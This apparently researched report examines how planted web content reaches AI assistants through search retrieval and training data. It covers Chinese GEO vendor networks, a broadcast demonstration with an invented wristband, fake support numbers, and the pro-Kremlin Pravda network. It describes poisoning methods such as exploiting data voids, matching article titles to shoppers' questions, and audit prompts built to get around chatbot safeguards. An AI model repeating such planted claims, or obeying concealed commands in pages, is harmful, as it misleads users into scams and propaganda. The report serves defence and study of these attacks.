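# Manipulated web content and the long-term reliability of AI answers: evidence and the case for governance

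## How does web content become an AI system's answer?

AI assistants are chatbots and AI search services that answer questions in prose. Most of what they can tell users about the world comes from text published on the web, which reaches them at two stages. Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of web text before anyone uses it. When a user asks a question, the assistant may also search the web and write its answer from the pages it finds. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore try to influence an assistant's answers, and advertisers, governments, fraudsters and activists all have reasons to do so.

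AI answers have a large audience. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 AP-NORC poll of 1,437 US adults, in which 60% said they used AI to find information at least some of the time, and a 2025 Salesforce survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries, 39% of whom used AI for product discovery and similar shopping tasks. Both shares have probably grown since. Many more people read AI answers without seeking them out, because Google puts a generated summary, the AI Overview, above its ordinary results for some queries. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, describes one audit of 55,393 trending queries in which 13.7% produced an Overview, rising to 64.7% for queries phrased as questions. Another audit, with a different sample, put the overall rate at 51.5%.

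### The fast route: search

In an imaginary example, the seller of a food supplement called Orvelin falsely claims on a blog that one capsule a day lowers blood pressure as well as prescription medicine does.

A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, must first visit the blog, and a search company must then add the page to its index, the stored catalogue that it searches instead of the live web. Google tells site owners to expect crawling to take a few days to a few weeks, but it can be much quicker. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article ranking himself first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest that never took place. The article appeared on his own little-visited website, and within 24 hours both ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot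 dog eating glory*.

When a user asks an assistant whether Orvelin lowers blood pressure, the assistant may answer from what the model learned in training, or it may search the web first. In the second case, called retrieval or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the assistant fetches web pages at the moment of the question and gives them to the model to answer from. Google adds a step called query fan-out, in which the model issues several related searches at once. A question about Orvelin might set off searches for its side effects or for the best supplements for blood pressure, which gives the blog more chances to turn up.

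Wen and colleagues describe retrieval as usually having two stages. A fast method such as keyword matching gathers candidate pages, then a finer comparison of meaning ranks them. Only the top few go forward, so a small change in a page's score can move it into that group or exclude it from the answer altogether. The selected pages enter the model's context, the text available to it as it writes, and the model composes an answer and attaches citations.

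Martinez writes the chance that an assistant cites a given page as a product:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search runs) × Pr(page retrieved, if search runs) × Pr(page cited, if retrieved)

With made-up values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the Orvelin blog would appear in one answer in ten. The first factor, whether the system searches the web, matters because ChatGPT ran no search in 57.8% of trials in one study that Martinez reviews, and a new web page could not have affected those answers. Among the retrieved pages, the most reproducible influences on citation are how directly a page addresses the question and how near the top of the context it appears. In an experiment from the same review, models given conflicting pages favoured a close match to the question over signs of credibility such as scientific references. The Orvelin seller can take advantage of this by titling the blog post with the exact question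 a customer would ask. The lack of other pages about Orvelin helps the seller even more. Researchers call such a gap a data void, meaning a question on which few reliable pages exist, so that a search finds poor ones by default.

The seller controls only the wording of the page and where it appears. The search company decides what to index, how to rank it and what to reject as spam, while the assistant's developer decides when to search and how many pages to pass to the model. Site owners can refuse access through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may fetch. OpenAI runs one crawler for ChatGPT's search results and another, GPTBot, for training data, and a site can admit either without the other. If a site admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one visit to the blog can collect the Orvelin claim for both search and training.

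### The slow route: training

The other route is through the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection taken mostly from the web. Developers adjust the weights a little for each batch of text. If the Orvelin page is in the collection, it affects those adjustments, but the model keeps no labelled copy of the page to find and delete.

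Much of the text used to train AI models comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. It supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three open training collections, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Commercial developers disclose less about their training data. Press Gazette reports that The New York Times, in its copyright suit against OpenAI, said Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an early model.

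Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a release of 2.14 billion pages, fetched between 7 and 20 August and published on 24 August. The crawler had never visited about 0.7 billion of the addresses before. A new blog post could therefore be in a public archive within weeks, but only if the crawler happened to visit it.

Developers then turn the archive into training text. Extraction software removes menus, layout and advertisements and keeps the plain text. Filters discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language, along with pages that a quality classifier scores poorly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that, of raw Common Crawl pages that had passed language identification, only 33.2% survived FineWeb's filters and 46.8% survived those of C4, an older collection. These filters test form and style, so a fluent, well-formatted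 page about Orvelin can pass them all without any check on whether the capsule lowers blood pressure.

After pretraining, the developer turns the raw model into an assistant through post-training, which includes instruction tuning on examples of good answers to requests. The developer then tests the model and releases it. Each developer decides when to stop collecting text and how long to train, so the time between the publication of a blog post and the release of a model trained on it varies, but it is usually months rather than days. Some developers shorten it by continual pretraining, which is further training of an existing model on newer text. It can also be years, because a developer may train a new model on old archives.

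The seller has even less control over this route than over the fast one. Graf and colleagues divide control among the site owners who decide whether outsiders can post, the crawler operators, and the developers who filter the results. A claim that occurs once among billions of pages may well leave no trace in the model's weights. But if it does leave one, the assistant can repeat the claim without searching or citing a source, so the user has no link to check.

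### What deleting the page undoes

If a regulator orders the seller to take the blog post down, removal mostly works on the fast route. Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool* explains that a deleted page drops out of its results once the crawler returns and finds it gone. The site's owner can ask Google to hide the address sooner, a request that usually takes up to a day to process and lasts about six months. Anyone else can ask Google to refresh a result, but only after the page has changed or been deleted. None of this affects other search engines or copies of the text at other addresses. OpenAI says ChatGPT's search takes about 24 hours to register a change to a site's robots.txt.

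The main difficulty is that other pages repeat a claim, sometimes while disputing it. After the hot-dog story came out, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that ranked her first, but it failed to displace Germain's. Germain told Scientific American that this was most likely because his BBC article and several blog posts had added weight to his claim by repeating it, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. This is one reporter's guess about one joke, but if he is right, a debunking of Orvelin could help keep the claim in circulation after the blog has gone.

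Deletion does much less on the slow route, because it stops future crawls from picking up the page but leaves earlier captures in place. Common Crawl says it cannot edit its archive files after publication and that it handles removal requests through a process suited to that design. Publishers dispute what the process achieves. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic checked the archive's file records and found no content file that appeared to have changed since 2016, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner, "You can't delete anything from it", referring to the file format, though he denies having misled publishers. Those publishers wanted to remove honest journalism, but the same format would also preserve a false health claim.

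A model that has already trained on the page is harder to correct. Deleting the blog does not change the model's weights, and Graf and colleagues note that repair may require training a new model from scratch. Even then, the developer has to know about the old capture of the page and exclude it from the new collection.

### Planted content, contamination and their neighbours

Planted content is material that someone publishes, openly or covertly, to change what AI systems say. The Orvelin post qualifies if the seller wrote it to influence AI assistants. Contamination is the lasting presence of planted content in the web sources, training data or weights that AI answers depend on. A planted post causes no contamination if it is taken down before any crawler copies it.

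Intent separates planted content from honest error. A health writer who misreads a trial and praises Orvelin in good faith has planted nothing, though the article may mislead an assistant just as badly. An assistant can also go wrong without any bad page, when the model invents a trial. Telling these cases apart from outside takes indirect evidence. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of how four chatbots handled Kremlin-linked falsehoods, looked for made-up web addresses, a common sign of invention, and found none. It also found several chatbots giving the same false answer to the same prompt, which is unlikely if each is making things up independently. It concluded that most of the trouble came from data voids, with little sign that anyone had successfully manipulated the models. The distinction between data voids and manipulation is not always clear, however, because someone can create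 a data void on purpose.

Machine-learning researchers often use "contamination" differently, to mean benchmark leakage, in which questions from a standard test get into the training data and inflate the model's score. Leakage makes test results misleading but doesn't necessarily introduce false claims into the model's answers. Model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model-written text, can also happen without anyone deliberately planting content.

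Ordinary search spam is more similar to planted content, but it is meant to rank high in a list of links, and a reader who clicks still lands on the seller's own site and can draw conclusions from that. Planted content is meant to influence the wording of the answer. The techniques overlap heavily (mass-produced pages, bought links, hidden text), and Google now counts attempts to manipulate its generative AI responses as spam. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google made this explicit on 15 May 2026 as a clarification of existing rules.

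### Where optimization becomes manipulation

Many people who write for AI assistants are doing nothing wrong. Generative engine optimization (GEO), now a commercial trade, means writing and placing web content so that assistants cite or repeat it. A clinic that sets out its opening hours clearly is practising GEO. Common Crawl has advised businesses that a presence in AI training data now matters as much as search rankings once did. Wen and colleagues point out that benign and malicious practitioners have the same goal, visibility, but accept different limits in pursuing it.

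Three tests mark those limits. Is the claim false? Is the sponsor hidden? Is independent agreement faked? Each can come out differently for the same product:

| What the Orvelin seller does | False claim? | Hidden sponsor? | Faked agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a real trial accurately on the company site | No | No | No |
| Makes the blood-pressure claim on the company site | Yes | No | No |
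| Secretly pays one blogger for an accurate review | No | Yes | No |
| Runs twenty "independent" sites that all cite the real trial | No | Yes | Yes |

Fact-checking catches only the case in the second row. Wen and colleagues observe that commercial optimization often works through accurate content that breaks no platform's rules. Agreement among separate sources is ordinarily good evidence, but in the last row's case, an assistant that draws on five of the twenty sites may present one company's opinion as a consensus. Google tells site owners that seeking "inauthentic" mentions across the web is less helpful than it might seem, since its systems favour quality and block spam. Google is describing its own product, and Germain's experiment is a reason to treat the claim with some caution.

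Some cases are hard to classify. A company that ranks its own product first on its own website hides nothing from visitors to the site. But if an assistant repeats the ranking without naming its source, the user can't tell that it came from the company, and the company may have counted on that. Google accepts paid links if the site owner marks them as sponsored in the page's code, but that label does little for someone who reads only the assistant's answer. Martinez adds the test of whether a page only informs its readers or also carries concealed commands to the model. Such commands are manipulation whatever they promote.

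### Three claims that need different evidence

Public argument about planted content often conflates three claims. One is that planted content exists, which an investigator can establish only by finding the pages and some sign of their purpose.

Another claim is that planted content changes answers. Testing this requires comparing answers with and without the content many times. Assistants' answers vary a good deal on their own, so a screenshot of one bad answer is little evidence of its cause. In one audit that Martinez reviews, the pages cited in AI Overviews overlapped by only 18% across two months, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results.

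The most serious claim is that planted content is making AI answers less reliable over time. Testing it requires asking assistants the same questions over months or years, scoring the answers the same way each time, and separating the effect of planted pages from the effects of other changes, including changes to the models. The other two claims could both be true while reliability improved, if developers improved their models and filters faster than people planting content improved their methods.

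## Who plants commercial content for AI assistants, and does it work?

A company that wants to appear in AI answers needs a steady supply of articles on many sites. Most companies cannot keep that up alone, so they hire a GEO vendor, an agency that sells visibility in AI answers. The best evidence on how vendors work comes from China, where a vendor writes promotional articles for its client and posts them through accounts it controls on content platforms, where anyone can publish. Assistants retrieve some of the articles and draw on them when people ask what to buy. Vendors may also pay websites to carry the articles. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, a reprint of a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, cites the head of a firm that runs one GEO program, who said that some once-unprofitable sites now publish hundreds of such articles a day and charge tens of yuan (several dollars)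 for each.

One vendor told CCTV that his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could put a client in the top three on any platform. He said he had to keep supplying new articles because the assistants' algorithms change every week. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) cites a Chinese media report that a boiler maker in Qingdao bought a six-month package and, during that period, came top when users of various assistants asked for boiler brands. Caixin Global describes vendors who work for listed companies ahead of earnings announcements, for about 50,000 yuan a quarter. They guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an assistant about the results will see the company's preferred version.

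All of these are sales claims. The research firm iiMedia estimated that the Chinese GEO industry took in almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, 67% more than the year before, but that shows only that clients believe in the product. Responsibility for the practice is hard to assign. According to the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, brands often claim not to know how their contractors operate, and platforms reply that they merely collect what is on the web.

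### The wristband with quantum sensors

CCTV tested the trade in its annual consumer-rights broadcast on 15 March 2026. An industry insider working with its reporters used a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System, bought openly on a Chinese e-commerce platform (China Media Project, 2026). He invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement" sensors and "black hole-level" battery life. The program wrote more than ten articles about it, with made-up customer feedback and a rating that placed it first in the industry, and posted two of them on accounts he had ready. Two hours later he asked an AI model about the Apollo-9. The model repeated the invented features, recommended the wristband to older users and cited an article posted that morning.

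This first result is less impressive because the invented name was a perfect data void. For a second, harder test, the insider posted 11 articles over three days: eight posed as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a customer's review. He then asked for a health wristband recommendation without naming a product, and two models put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

Some retellings go further than CCTV did. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, writes that two models recommended the wristband within hours, and others report that it ranked best in its category. CCTV did not name the models or say how many it tried or how often it repeated the question, so the demonstration does not show how often the method works. It is still good evidence that planted pages can change an answer, because the claims had no other possible source.

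The Star reports that some users were still getting the fake product as a recommendation a day after the broadcast, though most chatbots soon began to explain that it was not real. ByteDance said that such systems did not affect its chatbot Doubao. Alibaba said that they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model, but this does not address the problem, because the fake pages had worked through retrieval. Some major chatbots introduced clearer labels for commercial content after the broadcast.

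### From two purchased articles to a network

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, measured a commercial vendor's operation in ordinary use. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from the vendor and noted which accounts published them. One account was on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other was on 360kuai, a platform owned by the search company Qihoo 360. These are the only two articles in the study known to be paid for, and the researchers inferred that the others were.

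Their method relies on promotional articles having to name their clients. They collected the other articles from the two accounts, had a language model propose client names from the titles, and searched the platforms for other accounts that mentioned those names. They accepted an account into the network if it had published in 2025 or later and showed at least one of three signs of coordination: it promoted several clients, it shared near-copied titles with another account, or it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They then searched for further client names from the accepted accounts, repeating the process until they found few new accounts. They also covered Baijiahao, the self-publishing platform of the search company Baidu, starting from names they had found on Bilibili.

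They accepted 3,755 accounts in all and collected the articles of 2,016. They set aside 31 genuine news outlets and analysed the remaining 1,985 accounts, which had published 466,357 "placements", their word for articles they classified as paid promotion.

An annotator read the complete article lists of a sample of Bilibili accounts and found that 92.3% of those the rule had accepted belonged to the network (95% confidence interval 83–97%). This is only weak evidence that the rule can distinguish network accounts from ordinary ones, because most of the sample belonged to the network. Of the 72 accounts with a clear label, 65 were network accounts, so a rule that accepted every account would have been right 90% of the time. The rule rejected only two of the seven ordinary accounts, and Tang and colleagues concede that the sample is too small to show how well the rule excludes such accounts.

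The count of placements is even less certain. Only 11% of them name an identified client in the title, and the researchers labelled the rest using the title's format, a trained classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). The researchers call their counts lower bounds because their searches missed accounts, including an estimated third of the reachable ones on Bilibili. However, any ordinary articles mistaken for paid ones would inflate the count.

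Even with a generous allowance for error, this is a large operation. Excluding nationally known brands, 96% of placements promote ordinary commerce, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mostly gambling, sex services, counterfeits and the like. Consumer goods make up 36%, health products 17% and financial services 14%. Some of the ordinary goods could still do harm. For example, an assistant cited a page on a site outside the three platforms that ranks a brand of quercetin pills first for a "lung-clearing effect" supposedly 87% ahead of its rivals.

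### Accounts without readers

The median network account on Bilibili has 9 followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets in the same searches. One account with a news-style name has 3 followers and has published 915 placements for 44 clients. The median on Baijiahao is in the thousands, but on Bilibili at least, the vendor can't be counting on followers to read the articles. The articles are there for search engines and assistants to find. Most of the accounts seem to exist for this purpose. Excluding car-industry accounts, which mainly carry manufacturers' press releases, 68% of the Bilibili accounts published a placement as their first article.

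The articles have changed to suit AI assistants. Listicles, which rank or recommend products in a category, grew from 16% of placements on these Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while press releases declined. Chinese assistants were adding web search over the same period. Most of the growth came from new accounts. Those that joined in 2025 published half of that year's placements, and 79% of theirs were listicles, while the typical account active in both years barely changed what it published. In 2026, 63% of listicle titles included "top ten" or a similar ranking, and 51% included the year. Such titles look recent and match the wording of a shopper's question.

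Campaigns last for months. Among smaller clients with at least fifty placements, each client's longest campaign ran for a median of 196 days. A single title template for anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Articles from Bilibili reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title 1,394 times, about half of them within an hour. For the median smaller client on Bilibili, accounts shared 61.5% of their active weeks with another account promoting the same client, compared with 29.4% when the researchers shifted the dates at random. This comparison is partly circular, because posting at the same time was one of the signs used to include accounts in the network. The researchers therefore repeated the test without the accounts included on that sign alone, and 101 of 174 clients still showed more overlap than expected by chance.

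In a campaign for one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming the brand between June 2024 and September 2026. Many of them describe a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the brand as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. Of the 98 references behind those answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Google's AI Overviews, asked the same question, named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

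### What nine assistants cited and named

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants questions that the network's articles target, to see whether the bicycle case was typical. In the first set, nine questions asked for recommendations in a product category and a tenth asked for GEO vendors. Most assistants answered each question three times, for a total of 254 answers. For the nine product questions, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve.

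The share of these pages that came from the network depends on how strictly they are attributed. The strict count, 4.5%, includes only pages whose author is a known network account. The researchers treat it as a floor because it misses copies on other sites, although it falls to 3.9% once they remove pages by genuine news outlets. The extended count, 7.2%, adds pages on any site if the page's title matches a network article for the same client or its byline names a network account. The broad count, 20%, adds every page that mentions the client, including honest reviews and news stories, so it is a ceiling.

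A second set of questions tested whether answers named the network's clients. It covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns, each paired with a leading brand in its category from outside the network. Clients appeared in 52% of 334 answers and category leaders in 68%. The table includes results from both sets, so its shares of cited pages and its naming rates come from different questions.

| Assistant | Cited pages: strict | Cited pages: extended | Cited pages: broad | Answers naming client | Answers naming leader |
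|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

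Wenxin stands out because it draws heavily on Baijiahao, which belongs to the same company. The other assistants, apart from Metaso, cited the network's articles mostly through copies on other sites. The researchers could not trace any of ChatGPT's citations to the network at the two stricter levels. For ChatGPT, the paper's claim that every assistant cites the network's articles is therefore based only on pages that mention a client. The ChatGPT and Gemini rows are for old models (versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers accessed through APIs) and may not apply to what people use now. Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, is missing because it blocks access from abroad.

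### Why this does not prove that placements work

The study did not measure how often the same answers would name these companies if they had never hired a vendor, so the 52% is not the vendors' success rate. Some of the clients have independent coverage and might appear anyway. Category leaders are the wrong comparison for this purpose because they are already famous. It would be better to compare the clients with similar small brands that had no campaign, or to compare the same brands before and after they started to pay. The gap between 52% and 68% is also uncertain. With only 14 questions, it is not statistically significant once the analysis treats answers to the same question as related.

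The citation shares have a similar weakness. A cited page was available to the assistant, but the assistant may have taken the recommendation from another page or from what the model learned in training. In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page mentioned it and 15% of the time otherwise. Effective placements could explain this difference, but so could well-known brands appearing more often in both pages and answers. Tang and colleagues say that their results show association.

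Clients that published more did not appear in more answers, which suggests that planted articles did not drive the answers. Across the 14 clients, the correlation between the number of placements and how often answers named the client was indistinguishable from zero (−0.26, p = 0.37). All 14 were heavy publishers, which makes a relationship harder to see. A further test of 40 clients, ranging from light to heavy publishers, is more informative, and it found a correlation of almost exactly zero (−0.002). How often clients appeared depended on their category. They appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17% in four others, including cat food.

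This finding gives clients little reason to buy articles by the hundred. It also means that we can't infer the size of the effect from the size of the network, so a count like 466,357 is little evidence of how far answers have shifted. Placements may still work. A handful of pages may be enough, with the rest wasted, or clients in crowded categories may publish more because they find it harder to appear in answers. The data cannot separate these explanations.

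The marketing agency Fractl tested an invented company in simulated searches, and models recommended it in up to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Like the Apollo-9, the company had no reputation that could explain the result. But Fractl sells marketing, so it has an interest in the result, and the simulated searches skipped the difficult step of getting a page retrieved.

Planted articles are also less effective when the public record contradicts them. When asked whether a certain stock-advisory firm was reliable, the assistants mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers, even though network articles defended the firm. The vendors do better at advertising themselves. When asked to recommend a GEO vendor, the assistants named at least one network-promoted vendor in 21 of 25 answers.

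### After the broadcast

CCTV's report had used ranked lists as its example, and the network published fewer of them afterwards. Ranking titles fell from 50% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Among 135 accounts with enough articles before and after the broadcast, 60% reduced their share of rankings. However, the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

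The bicycle campaign changed later and more abruptly. It kept publishing rankings through the summer, but in the first days of September, 71 of its 80 placements took other forms. Most of the 71 were "corrections", articles that call rankings or AI answers misleading and then present the client's "real" standing. The accounts were largely the same as before. On 2 September, China's internet regulator had published a bulletin that named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning.

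The timing suggests evasion, but Tang and colleagues are rightly cautious about that explanation because they had only titles and dates. Clients may have started ordering different articles for commercial reasons, and nothing in the data connects the September switch to the bulletin. Whatever the motive, a filter trained to spot "top ten" lists would have missed most of the bicycle campaign by September.

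### Fake shops and fake phone numbers

Fraudsters need to get only one detail into an answer, such as a web address or phone number, and a user who acts on it can lose money immediately. Most tests in this area come from firms that sell fraud protection, which have a commercial interest in alarming results.

Podqi, which sells protection against counterfeits, put the same questions about 151 brands to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in September 2026 and collected 6,795 answers. The questions asked, for example, which websites sell a brand and whether it ships internationally (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it (about 5% of all answers), 34% gave the link without comment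 and 9% advised against it.

Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, adds that risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery, at 16%, and that large brands fared about twice as well as small ones. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. The overall rate of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing, but both rounds took place in the same month, which is too short a period to establish a trend. Podqi wrote the questions itself and did not observe real shoppers, so the test does not estimate how many people lost money.

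Podqi's count also doesn't isolate planted content. It includes abandoned web addresses as risky, along with fake shops and suspected counterfeiters, and the assistants sometimes invented regional shops for brands that have none. Nobody planted the abandoned addresses or the invented shops, though a fraudster can register an abandoned address later and wait for assistants to send customers there.

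In 2025, Netcraft, which also sells protection, asked chatbots running GPT-4.1 models for the login pages of 50 brands. Help Net Security's *You can't trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages* reports that 34% of the web addresses they suggested did not belong to the brand, though most of these were unregistered or inactive. A year later, the company ran nearly 3,000 queries through four answer engines and found links to live sites that attackers controlled, according to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). The two tests used different systems, which could partly explain the shift from mostly inactive addresses to live ones.

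Live fake shops can also reach an assistant without anyone targeting it. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT linked to sites that cloned the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm and stole payment details. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have deliberately "poisoned" ChatGPT's sources, according to *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026). That is a suspicion, and a fake shop built to deceive people through ordinary search could produce the same result.

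The intent is clearer when the planted content is a phone number. Gizmodo reported on research by the security company Aurascape, which found that scammers' fake support numbers had appeared in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. In September 2026, the Israeli researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described a larger campaign in a study known as Dark Sourcery. They found thousands of new automated posts a day putting fake support numbers on government and university websites and on social media. A customer who asks an assistant how to cancel a flight may get one of these numbers and reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the official rate.

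The researchers' system detected attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how often assistants give out fake phone numbers. Removing the posts is only a partial fix because assistants can still find archived copies.

Google told the researchers that its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws did not cover misleading AI output. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. This variation is a poor reason to dismiss a fake phone number. If one answer in fifty contained the number, a reviewer might well fail to reproduce it, but many stranded passengers would still call it.

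## Has political propaganda been planted for chatbots to repeat?

Political sponsors can do what the Chinese vendors do and publish many articles on many sites that hardly anyone reads. The largest suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It is separate from Pravda.ru, an older Russian news site.

*Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, was the first public account of the network. It describes 193 sites in three groups. The largest group has 147 sites, the oldest from 2013, and carries mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 sites appeared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and are aimed at Russian speakers there. The last five, whose names begin with "pravda", started publishing in June 2023 for readers in Western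 countries that support Ukraine. None of the sites carries original material. Software copies text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. Machine translation rendered the name of the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". The five "pravda" sites posted 152,464 copied articles in under three months.

Archived copies of the Pravda network's earliest sites show the logo of TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in 2025 for running the network, but the network still relays content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

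### How much it publishes, and for how many readers

Most coverage of the network repeats a figure of 3.6 million articles a year. It comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. Its researchers picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled up the average of 213 articles to the whole network. The result depends heavily on which sites they picked. The Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the estimate would fall by almost half. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten together. The projection is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian outlet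 Detector Media, puts the network's total output at more than 3.7 million items. Many of these are the same text at different addresses.

Hardly anyone reads the sites. The one for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. The median Telegram channel in the network had eight subscribers. Readership was once higher. VIGINUM found that the five "pravda" sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

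### Are machines the intended audience?

The American Sunlight Project concluded that software is the likeliest audience for the "pravda" sites. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve it. The sites are hard for people to use, with no search function, overlapping pictures and scrolling that often fails. The operators make no visible effort to win readers, although Russian propagandists have spent heavily on human audiences elsewhere. The sites also appeared within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) adds that the network gives crawlers a sitemap, a directory that lets them collect its pages quickly. It considers it almost certain that the operators want to shape models' answers.

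Most of this evidence has other explanations. VIGINUM also found automated copying on the network's older sites, many of which predate ChatGPT by years. Ordinary websites publish sitemaps to help search engines, and VIGINUM thought the network's search optimization was meant to reach a wide audience. A cheap operation that tried and failed to find an audience would also have poor pages and few readers. The network gives sanctioned outlets a way around European restrictions, which may be reason enough to run it. The American Sunlight Project itself lists two possible motives besides influencing chatbots: filling the web with pro-Russian claims so that people and reference works come across them, and making a claim more believable by showing it to people in several places. It says all three motives could apply at once.

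NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) quotes the most direct statement of intent. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread some of Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard offers no evidence that he helps to run it. His talk is good evidence that Russian propagandists were discussing the idea of influencing AI. That is a plausible reason for the network's growth since 2023, though it can't be why anyone built the first sites in 2013.

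### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories that the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked about the story neutrally. A "leading" prompt assumed that it was true and asked for details. A "malign" prompt was meant to produce misinformation and sometimes included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's analysts scored an answer as misinformation if it repeated the story as fact or with only a caveat urging caution. A third of the answers met this definition, 48% debunked the story, and 18% gave no useful response.

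*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal in 2025, reports an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok on 22 April 2025, about six weeks after NewsGuard's report. The researchers adapted five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard's and wrote three about broad claims that major media had debunked. The other five matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers entered every prompt in four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 32 answers per prompt. They counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if the chatbot confirmed the false claim.

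| | NewsGuard | *LLMs grooming or data voids?* |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 stories in 3 styles) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.6% | 5% (21) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% (56) | 8% (34) |

The two audits nearly agree on how often chatbots link to Pravda when broad prompts are excluded. In the later audit, the three broad prompts produced no Pravda links in 96 answers, NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 in 160, and the prompts matched to Pravda stories produced 20 in 160. Without the broad prompts, the rate is 11%, close to the 12% in NewsGuard's own audit. That audit had no broad prompts to exclude, because NewsGuard chose only stories that the network had spread.

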